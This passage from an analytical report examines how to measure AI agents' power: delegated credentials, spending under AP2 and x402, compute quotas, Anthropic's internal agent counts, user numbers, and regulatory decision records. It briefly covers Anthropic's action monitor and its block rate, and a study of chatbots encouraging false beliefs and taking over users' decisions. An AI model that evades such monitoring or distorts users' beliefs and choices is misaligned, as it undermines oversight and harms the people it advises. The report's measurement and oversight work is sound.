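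Other drafts address those gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but gives no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or checking the chain. They propose six ways of doing so, some of which disclose only part of the chain, so an auditor might learn that a chain exists without being able to count its members. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent format for the `act` claim, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines multi-step delegation with evidence of the user's consent. All three are individual proposals, and Internet-Drafts expire after about six months unless someone renews them.

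The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists largely of questions. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes a demonstration project as still planned. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis.

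NIST asks whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and the answer directly affects the indicators. If the office assistant got a new identity for every task, each identity would have one principal and a grant lasting a few minutes, even if the same software served all 200 employees. An auditor would then have to group the identities by their common origin. Entra allows this by recording the blueprint behind each agent.

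## Money and computing resources under an agent's control

People who give an agent authority to act often also let it spend money, either by paying for things directly or by starting computers that its deployer pays for at the end of the month. Banks and cloud companies keep exact records of both kinds of spending. These appear to be the firmest indicators of power so far, but there are several correct ways to measure how much money an agent controls, and the results can differ by thousands of dollars for the same agent in the same week.

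### Balance, limit, flow and reversibility

Suppose an agent buys supplies from an account that holds $20,000. It may spend up to $500 a day, and a manager reviews its purchases once a week. The *balance* is the money the agent can reach, the *limit* is the most it may spend in a set period, and the *flow* is what it does spend. If B is the balance, L the daily limit and T the number of days between reviews, the most the agent can spend before anyone looks is

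min(B, L × T)

If an agent has access to $20,000 and a spending limit of $500 a day, the most it can spend in a week is the smaller of $20,000 and $500 × 7, which is $3,500. Without the limit, it could spend the full $20,000. If the agent bought only $60 of printer paper that week, its flow (the amount it actually spent) was $60, but it could still have spent $3,500.

The formula also helps find weak limits. With a review every six weeks, L × T is $21,000, so the agent could empty the account before the first review. If the account refills automatically, B no longer limits total spending. If the daily limit applies to each payment card rather than to the account, ten agents with a card each could together spend $5,000 a day and empty the account in four days.

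*Reversibility* concerns how much of the money the firm could get back. Suppose the agent spends $2,000 of its $3,500 on refundable train tickets and transfers the other $1,500 to a stranger who won't return it. The irreversible share of the flow is 1,500/3,500, or 43%. But if nothing prevented the agent from sending the stranger everything, its capacity for irreversible spending was the full $3,500. Refund periods also run out, so the firm may be able to recover less if it reviews the spending later. And a refund doesn't undo what a purchase achieved, for example if thousands of people have already read an advertisement the agent bought.

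### Card and bank records

When an agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card records the card number, the merchant and its type of business, the amount, the time, and whether the bank approved the payment. The final charge arrives later and may differ from the approved amount, for example when a hotel first reserves a deposit. Adding both entries would count the same purchase twice. A refund is a separate entry. A bank transfer record lists the two accounts, the amount, the date and usually a short reference.

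The bank's records cover the flow of money, the balance and any limit the bank itself enforces well. It is harder to tell from them whether a payment can be reversed, because that depends on the merchant's terms and the rules for that kind of payment. Cardholders can often dispute a charge, but it is usually harder to recover a bank transfer that the account holder authorised.

Neither record reliably shows whether a person or an agent made the payment. A simple remedy is to give the agent its own virtual card (a card number with no physical card) with a separate spending limit. If nobody else uses the number, every charge on that card was made by the agent.

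### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to record who authorised an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. According to Eco's *AP2 agent payments protocol explained*, AP2 produces proof of approval, which a separate card, bank or cryptocurrency system can then use to settle the payment.

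The proof consists of *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for. AP2 launched with three kinds, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. The version released in April 2026, specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two: a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money.

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples wants a train ticket to Leeds, but only if it costs less than £60, and she will be in meetings all day. Software that doesn't use a language model shows her the conditions for the purchase on a screen, and she signs them. This creates a pair of *open mandates*, which contain the agent's public key so that others can check the agent's signature. The mandates should expire as soon as the task allows.

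The agent finds a ticket for £52, and the rail company sends it a signed description of the purchase. The agent signs two *closed mandates* for exactly that purchase. A hash, a short code computed from the text, ties each mandate to the description, so any later change to the train or the price would cause a mismatch. The rail company checks the purchase against the engineer's conditions, and the company that stores her card details checks the payment before releasing a credential for it. The rail company and its payment processor return signed receipts, even for purchases they refuse.

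If the engineer had been at her desk, she could have approved the closed mandates herself. AP2 records are unusually good evidence of an agent's freedom to spend because they distinguish purchases that a person approved one by one from those the agent signed within a person's conditions. An auditor can total each kind separately. Unused open mandates also show how much more the agent may spend. Twenty small mandates of £60 each, for example, add up to £1,200.

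The mandates also have gaps. An approved agent provider may sign an open mandate in place of the user, so the mandate doesn't always prove that the user signed anything. One company may fill several or all of AP2's roles, in which case its receipts don't independently confirm one another. The specification doesn't set a retention period for the records, and it doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. Mandates also don't include the balance behind the card.

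### Payments that anyone can read

Most public figures on agents' spending come from a different system, x402. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, compares four emerging standards for agent payments, including AP2. It finds that x402 is the most widely used and the only one whose full volume is public.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402, a way for programs to pay websites. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. When a program requests something from a website, the website replies with this code and a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a *facilitator* checks the authorisation and submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Nearly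 all the money is in USDC, a *stablecoin*, or digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar.

The ledger shows the paying and receiving wallets, the amount and the time, but not what the buyer received. Anyone can look up a wallet's balance. No card issuer can reverse a payment, so a buyer who wants a refund depends on the seller.

FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which relays figures from the analysis company Chainalysis, reports that 87% of on-chain payments by AI agents were between $0.0001 and $0.10. An agent with a $500 daily limit could make 50,000 one-cent purchases a day. Hodge points out that such payments would trigger almost no alarms based on value but almost every alarm based on number, because banks set those alarms for human customers.

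Counts of x402 payments differ greatly between sources. The table compares the counts from Hodge and FintecDaily with those in Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the academic study *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
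|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, adjusted |
| Ling and colleagues, Base blockchain only | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | From May 2025; published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| FintecDaily, all blockchains | To September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Bitquery, five blockchains | August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

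The average payment is about 26 cents in Hodge's count and $142 in Bitquery's. Bitquery counted every payment with the same technical form, and almost all the money in its count went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Bitquery estimates that the agents themselves moved about as much money as a used car costs.

Ling and colleagues applied several counting rules to the same 280 days on Base, a blockchain run by Coinbase, and got very different totals. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed a payment of this kind gave $42.3 billion. Counting only transfers with the right kind of authorisation reduced the total to $772 million, and requiring a known x402 facilitator reduced it to the $44.1 million in the table. Only $13.3 million of that reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue.

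### How much of the volume is artificial

Most of the $44.1 million isn't evidence of agents buying things either. Ling and colleagues traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receiving wallets sent it, then sorted the payments into three groups.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
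| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: no link found between payer and recipient | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a collecting wallet run by the same operator, and the collecting wallet sent 98% of the money it received back to the funder.

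This cost operators little because the facilitators paid the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Some public rankings order services by number of payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate the count. The largest sustained fall in payments began when the main facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, though some operators were winding down their campaigns that month anyway.

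The internal group needs more caution than the fictitious one because it could include a company that runs wallets for real customers and uses the ledger for its own bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine, independent spending, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure covers payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue where the researchers found no link between payer and seller. Even the higher figure is less than half of the headline total.

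Hodge used simpler screens on his larger sample. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for payers that behaved like AI agents. His looser test required payments that averaged under a dollar and varied in size. His stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million.

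The requirement that payment amounts vary is questionable. Ling and colleagues note that an agent calling a data service at a fixed price will make identical payments all day, and Hodge accepts that his test would mistake such an agent for a script. A script that buys at changing prices could also pass as an agent. His 7.5% is therefore not a true upper limit, though it would have to be too low by a very large factor for agents to be the main users of x402.

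Forwarding also inflates totals. If $10 passes through five wallets, the ledger shows $50 of payments. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that, on one day at one x402 payment router, addresses that forwarded at least 95% of what they received accounted for at least 42% of the volume.

Other designs leave individual purchases off the ledger. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and its partner Tempo, offers *sessions*, in which an agent authorises a spending limit once and then makes many small payments without a ledger entry for each. An auditor who counted ledger entries could therefore see only one session when the agent had made a thousand purchases. According to Visa, the protocol settled only about $25,000 in its first weeks in spring 2026.

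### Who controls a wallet

Anyone with a wallet's private key, a secret number that works like a password, can spend what the wallet holds. The ledger proves that a payment was signed with the right key, but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent signed it. An engineer and her agent may even hold copies of the same key.

Labels in public data don't reliably identify the payments or addresses that AI agents control. *Agentic payments*, a dataset from the blockchain-data company Dune, selects payments by protocol and covers both AI agents and other automated services. Owners can declare in public registers that an agent uses a certain address, but Hodge reports that nobody verifies these declarations and most participants don't make them.

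The balance of an agent's wallet may be a poor measure of what the agent can spend. A wallet might hold $20,000 while its signing software limits spending to $500 a day. Another might hold $5 but get a refill every hour from its owner's main account.

The number of wallets is also misleading. On Base, 112 wallets made just over half of the payments, but when Ling and colleagues grouped the linked wallets, they found only three operators behind them. Grouping can mislead as well, because companies that manage agents' wallets often fund thousands of them from one account, as someone faking payments would.

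The timing of payments gives a small clue about whether people or agents sign them. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varied over the day, where 0 means perfectly even. The typical payer of advertised services scored 0.79, while the typical payer in a linked group scored 0.12. A daily rhythm suggests that people's needs drive the payments, but it doesn't show who signs them, because an agent responding to its owner's requests would follow the same rhythm. The best evidence is the deployer's record of which agents can use which keys and what limits apply.

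### Computing an agent uses and computing it can start

Agents spend some of this money on computing. FintecDaily reports that the largest category of x402 purchases is model inference (running an AI model to get an answer). Agents also use a lot of computing that they don't buy and can't direct, and records of this use indicate something quite different from records of purchases.

The office assistant runs on the model provider's computers, but using them doesn't let it decide what they do next. The provider charges by the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A high count shows that an agent is busy or inefficient. If an agent sends the same 50,000-token report with each of 20 requests, the provider counts a million tokens of input. The same count also represents more computing on a large model than on a small one.

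An agent that can start machines in its deployer's cloud account can run programs of its own choosing, train a small model or start more agents. The main limit is a *quota*, the maximum amount of a resource that an account may use at one time, such as 100 machines of a certain type. A quota resembles a spending limit, but it usually applies to the whole account, so several agents and people may share it. A quota of 100 machines also doesn't guarantee that the cloud company will have 100 free.

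The cloud bill shows which kinds of machines ran, for how many hours and at what price. It doesn't show how much work they did, because an idle machine costs the same as a busy one. It also may not show who started a machine. The cloud company's activity log records that under whichever identity the agent used.

A payment limit can do little to restrict an agent's spending if the agent can also start machines. Suppose the purchasing agent with the $500 daily card limit can also start up to 100 machines at $4 an hour each. It could run up $9,600 a day, or $67,200 before the weekly review, without using the card. An auditor who looked only at the account balance and the card limit would report a weekly maximum of $3,500. Setting a cloud budget doesn't necessarily stop the machines, because many budgets only send a warning when spending passes a threshold.

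The right to start further agents matters even if each new agent has few permissions, because it lets an agent do many things at once. The quota on agents running at the same time may be much higher than the number the deployer expects.

### How many agents are running

Little's law, a standard result in the study of queues, connects the number of agents running with how often they start and how long they last:

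N = λ × W

Here N is the average number of agents running, λ is the number that start per hour, and W is their mean duration in hours. If 600 agents start every hour and each runs for half an hour, 300 are running on average. The law holds over a long enough period if agents finish about as fast as new ones start. Durations can vary widely, but using the median for W would make N far too low if most agents ran for seconds and a few ran all day.

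The law also means that a reader can tell little from N alone about what the agents are doing. Three hundred agents could be running because 6,000 start every hour and last three minutes each, or because 300 start each day and last 24 hours each. The first pattern might come from a customer-service system answering short questions, and the second from a research group running long experiments. Start times and durations in the deployer's log would distinguish the two.

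The log should also record what started each agent, because the share of agents started by other agents is a better sign of delegated control over computing than the number running. Suppose people start 300 agents an hour, and half of all agents each start one more. The total is then 300 + 150 + 75 and so on, or 600 starts an hour, half of them by other agents. If nine in ten agents each started one more, the total would be 3,000 starts an hour, and with each agent running for half an hour, 1,500 would be running at a time. If every agent started another, the number would keep growing until a quota, a budget or a person stopped it.

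### Anthropic's figures on its own agents

The best-known figure of this kind comes from data Anthropic published in September 2026 on its own use of AI. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. The count leaves out any agents that ran elsewhere in the company.

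By Little's law, 30,000 agents running at once could mean 60,000 starts an hour if agents ran for half an hour on average, or 1,250 an hour if they ran for a day. The reports on Anthropic's announcement give neither the start rate nor the average duration. They also don't specify whether an agent waiting for a reply counts as running, or how many of the agents were started by other agents.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic also reported that a monitoring system checked every action before it went ahead and analysed more than a billion decisions in August. If those decisions all came from the same 30,000 running agents, each agent made about one every 80 seconds. The system blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything dangerous or that the monitor was lenient. A second system, which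 reviews activity afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and about 50 of those transcripts went to people.

Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. It measured this separately from the number of agents, using internal work records that included Slack messages and other documents. The ratings follow a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people, and none was at AL5. The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, about six months earlier.

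The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that Claude controls 26% of the company's research budget or computers. Someone still gives Claude the task and can stop it. The figure also depends on how research is divided into tasks and how someone judges who led each one. A person who writes a two-line instruction may have made the only decision that mattered, such as which model to train next.

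Anthropic's computing figures come closer to measuring allocation. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12%. Soni reports that the company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. The higher share for AI-run research could mean that agents choose safety projects more often, or that people assign them more of that work. Only a record of who approved each use of the computers could distinguish these explanations.

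All of these figures are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which will at least let outsiders follow a trend if its methods stay the same. The most useful additions to the count of agents would be the rate at which agents are started, the share started by other agents, and the amount of computing an agent can claim without asking anyone.

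## Users reached and decisions affected

Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI system to advise on 100,000 applications a year. The system recommends approving or refusing each one, and one of 50 reviewers then makes the decision. The reviewers override the system 2,000 times. In 9,000 cases, the applicant gets a different answer from the one an unaided reviewer would have given. The system's reach could be measured as 50 users, 100,000 applications advised on, zero decisions made by the system itself, or 9,000 decisions changed by its advice.

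| Quantity | In the housing office | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the system | 50 reviewers | Account records |
| Decisions it touches | 100,000 | The office's logs |
| Decisions it makes without review | 0, at least officially | The rules about who signs off |
| Decisions that come out differently because of it | 9,000 | An experiment, since ordinary logs can't supply it |

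Published figures on AI systems mostly cover the first quantity, users, probably because they are easiest to count. But a system with 50 users can affect 100,000 applicants who never log in to it. Even a system used by a billion people may change few of their decisions. Only the fourth quantity measures power in Dahl's sense.

### What user counts include

A *weekly active user* is someone who used a service at least once in a seven-day period, and a *monthly active user* is someone who did so in a month. Companies generally can't observe people directly, so they count accounts or devices. Someone with two accounts may count twice, and a family that shares one account may count once. Each active user adds one to the total, whether they asked one question or 500.

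Writers often confuse weekly users with monthly users. A chatbot might have 100 users in a month, 60 who use it every week and 40 who use it only once, ten in each of the four weeks. It would then have 100 monthly users but 70 weekly users. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May, then describes this as about one in eight people using it every week. OpenAI's own weekly figure at the time, 900 million, would be closer to one in nine.

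User counts can also cover different products. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models reached more than a billion active users. This figure covered ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The quoted statement doesn't specify whether users were counted weekly or monthly. On 29 September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). These two figures don't show that the number of users grew by 20% in two months.

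More than 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Paying for a service is a better sign of reliance than opening it once a week, though many people pay for subscriptions they hardly use.

Few AI users seem to use an agent that can run code. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported over 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 2 million for Codex, or about one Codex user for every 450 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT also has agent features, so the Codex figure leaves out some agent users. Still, a combined total for the two products would consist almost entirely of chatbot users.

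ChatGPT's user count doesn't include people who use OpenAI's models through another company's application. OpenAI reported that its interfaces for such applications processed over 15 billion tokens a minute, but this figure measures the volume of text rather than the number of users.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. These users, whom the Act calls "recipients", include anyone who actively views or interacts with the service, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. A service that reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated "very large", which brings extra obligations.

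The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. It is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks from the service (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is still unclear how the rules will work for a chatbot, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

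The figure OpenAI publishes for the DSA is much smaller than its weekly count, and the two differ in almost every respect:

| | Announced count | DSA count |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | About 185.6 million |
| Area | Worldwide | European Union |
| Product | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's online search features |
| Period | One week | Average month in the six months to 30 September 2026 |

The second number is about 15% of the first, but that may not be the EU's share of ChatGPT's users. The DSA figure is larger because it counts users by month instead of by week, and smaller because it leaves out people who never use search. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is greater. OpenAI says in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that it calculated the figure solely to comply with the Act and that nobody should use it for other purposes.

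That warning is reasonable, but the DSA figure is probably the better of the two for tracking one product in one region over time, because a law determines what it should include. Digital Watch reports that the average rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to 31 March 2025. A year later it was about 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. Some of this growth may not come from new users. If OpenAI made ChatGPT search the web for more questions, more existing users would count as recipients of its search service without doing anything differently.

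The law doesn't require every company to count the same way, either. The search company DuckDuckGo estimates its DSA figures from surveys of how often people search. For June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* gives 22.2 million recipients for its search engine, plus or minus 1.6 million, and 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai, plus or minus 618,000. Duck.ai's margin of error is as large as the estimate, so the apparent rise from 0.4 million six months earlier may not be real. OpenAI gives no margin of error for its figure.

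### Public records of automated decisions

Some official records include decisions, which user counts don't, and a few have a field for whether software or a person made each decision.

The DSA created a very large record of this kind. When an online platform removes a post, hides it or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. All but small platforms must also submit the statement to the Commission's public database. One field shows whether automated tools detected the content, and another shows whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The number of "fully automated" entries is therefore a count of decisions made without human review, the third quantity in the housing example.

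The platforms fill in these fields themselves, which leaves room for inconsistency. "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who studies each post or one who clicks through hundreds of suggestions an hour. "Automated" doesn't necessarily mean AI, because a simple program that compares images with a list of banned ones also qualifies. The database contains only restrictions, so if a platform's software checks 10 million posts and removes 50,000, the other 9.95 million decisions don't appear.

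EU trading records go further and identify the algorithm. Investment firms must report their transactions to a national regulator. For trades where the firm itself chose what to buy or sell, the report contains codes for the person or algorithm responsible for that decision and the one responsible for carrying out the trade. A firm must give each algorithm its own code and use it consistently, so a regulator can add up all the trades that one algorithm made. Few other records allow such a direct measurement of a single system's reach.

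Each firm assigns these codes itself, so if 20 firms buy the same trading software, it will appear under 20 codes and look like 20 small systems instead of one large one. When a person and an algorithm both help carry out a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance, so two firms with the same division of work could report different answers.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and mark some as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part. In the UK, central government departments publish descriptions of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which has fields for how often officials use a tool and what they review.

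Both registers list systems rather than individual decisions, so a tool that summarizes one team's meetings and a tool that scores every benefit claim in the country each add one entry. The number of entries may also rise simply because departments have become better at reporting. The descriptions of scale and human review are more useful than the count, but they are hard to add up or compare because officials write them in their own words.

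### Overrides and changed outcomes

None of these records shows whether software changed a decision. The usual substitute is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people reject. In the housing office, people rejected 2,000 of 100,000 recommendations, or 2%.

For many of the 98% of recommendations that reviewers did not override, they may have made the same decision without the system. The system changed 9,000 outcomes and left the other 91,000 as they would have been without it, but the logs would look the same if it had changed 500 or 50,000. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the advice may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading it.

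The office could find out more by withholding the advice on 10,000 applications chosen at random. The system would still produce a recommendation for every application, but it would store the recommendations for these 10,000 without showing them to the reviewer. On average, the two groups of applications would differ only in whether the reviewer saw the advice, so any difference in their outcomes beyond what chance would produce must come from the advice. The group without advice supplies the second probability in Dahl's formula, that of an outcome without the system.

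But comparing average approval rates can miss most of the effect. Suppose the advice turned 5,000 refusals into approvals and 4,000 approvals into refusals. Reviewers would then approve 41,000 applications with the advice and 40,000 without it, or about 41% and 40%. The difference is one percentage point, although the system changed 9% of the outcomes. With 10,000 applications in the smaller group, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about half a point, so the office could hardly tell the difference from zero. If the system had changed 4,500 outcomes in each direction, the true difference would be exactly zero.

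The two approval rates put only loose limits on how many outcomes changed. If *a* is the approval rate with advice and *b* is the rate without it, the share of changed outcomes, *c*, satisfies

|a − b| ≤ c ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

In this case, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

The stored recommendations make a much better estimate possible, because the office can separate the applications that the system wanted to approve from those it wanted to refuse. Scaled up to all 100,000 applications, the results would look like this:

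| Recommendation | Applications | Approved without advice | Approved with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 41,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | +5,000 |
| Refuse | 59,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | −4,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 40,000 | 41,000 | +1,000 |

Adding the first two differences without their signs gives 9,000. The differences within the rows are about 12 and 7 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance. The calculation assumes that advice only pulls reviewers towards the recommendation. If some reviewers react against it, opposite changes will also cancel within a row, and the true number of changed outcomes will be more than 9,000.

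Reviewers who have seen thousands of recommendations may have learned the system's habits and apply them even when the advice is missing, which would make the system's effect look too small in the experiment. They may also have lost practice at deciding alone. The experiment's baseline is how today's reviewers decide without advice, which may differ from how reviewers decided before the office bought the system. The count of 9,000 also does not show whether the new decisions were better, which would require checking them against the housing rules.

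Withholding advice could be dangerous in some settings, such as a hospital where the system warns of drug interactions. If the system decides alone, there is no human decision to compare with, so the office would need people to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

### Decisions people hand to a chatbot

Many people ask a chatbot for help with private decisions whose outcomes no official records, such as whether to leave a partner or accept a job. Some of the best evidence on how fully they hand over such decisions comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.

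The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from the facts or from their own values. In *reality distortion*, the assistant encourages false beliefs. In *value judgment distortion*, users let it decide what is right or wrong. In *action distortion*, they leave it to make or carry out choices that depend on their values, such as what to write to an ex-partner. The second and third are the closest to handing over decisions, and the study rated them on a scale with four levels:

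| Level | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps users clarify their own values | Users stay in control, and the assistant helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask its opinion but keep the final say | Users ask for direction on minor decisions, such as whether to send a message now |
| Moderate | Users regularly let it judge right and wrong | Users regularly hand over some significant decisions |
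| Severe | Users systematically leave moral judgment to it | Users hand over many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

The ratings measure only the potential for distortion. A high rating means that the user gave the assistant an opportunity to shape a decision, but the assistant may not have changed it. For example, someone who asks for the exact wording of a difficult letter may get just what they wanted to express.

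A small AI model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The small model removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so the study probably missed some of these conversations.

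Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates of severe potential for distorted value judgments and distorted actions were lower, though each was above one in 10,000.

Moderate cases were much more common than severe ones. To study typical patterns, the researchers grouped conversations rated moderate or severe: 13,172 for actions, 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for reality distortion. If these all came from the main sample, they make up about 0.9%, 0.5% and 0.5% of it. Handing over actions would then be the most common category across both levels combined, although reality distortion was the most common at the severe level.

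Moderate or severe ratings were much more common on some subjects than others. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so a chatbot used less for programming could have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved the same way.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This estimate applies Claude's rate to other chatbots, although the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between providers. Multiplying these rates by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would not give the number of people who have such conversations, because the rates are shares of conversations and one person may have dozens in a week.

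The study's biggest gap is that the researchers could tell a user had acted on the assistant's advice only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Signs of this kind appeared in 0.018% of conversations for actions and 0.048% for reality distortion, where users had adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. The researchers found none for value judgments. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to return to the conversation and report it.

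Rating one conversation at a time can also understate severity. The severe level for actions requires a user to hand over decisions in several areas of life. If someone asks Claude about a job, a marriage and a pension in three separate conversations, each could be rated moderate rather than severe.

User ratings are an unreliable measure of distortion because people can't report being misled if they don't know it happened. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was lower when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but higher when they had come to believe something false. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. That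 may be because people handed over more decisions, or because different people were leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow users across several conversations, and randomised trials. In a trial, the chatbot could ask a random half of consenting users what they were inclined to do before it gave them any advice. A month later, researchers would ask all the users what they had done. Comparing the two groups would show whether the chatbot's question changed people's decisions. To measure the effect of the advice, the trial would also need a group that received no advice.

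## Where the records are kept and who can read them

An indicator can be computed only if someone kept the right record and lets others read it. Suppose the office assistant buys the engineer's £84 ticket to Leeds and emails her the confirmation. The assistant runs on her laptop in Claude Code or Cowork, signs in through Microsoft Entra, and uses the firm's Google mail and cloud accounts. Up to nine systems may hold a trace of the purchase, and several delete it within a month.

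### Who holds a trace of one purchase

The retention periods in the table are defaults. Those in the first three rows come from Anthropic's *Data usage* and *API and data retention*, and Google is the source for mail. Pothuraju (2024), a moderator on Microsoft's support site, gives the periods for Entra's sign-in logs.

| Holder | What it can see | Default retention | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
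| The engineer's laptop | The whole session, in plain text | 30 days in Claude Code | The engineer, and probably the firm's IT staff |
| The model provider | The text that the model received and wrote, including its requests to use tools | Up to 30 days for most models on Anthropic's API | The provider's authorised staff, and courts or authorities with the legal power |
| The maker of the agent product | A transcript of the session, if staff use Claude Enterprise accounts | 6 years | The firm's compliance team |
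| The firm's telemetry system | Tool names, timings and approvals, with content only if the firm asks for it | None until the firm switches it on | The firm's security team |
| The firm's cloud account | Which identity read or changed which data, where such logging is on | 30 days for data-access logs in Google Cloud | Administrators with the right role |
| The firm's identity system | Which account signed in to which service | 7 or 30 days in Entra, depending on the licence | Staff with a role that can read logs |
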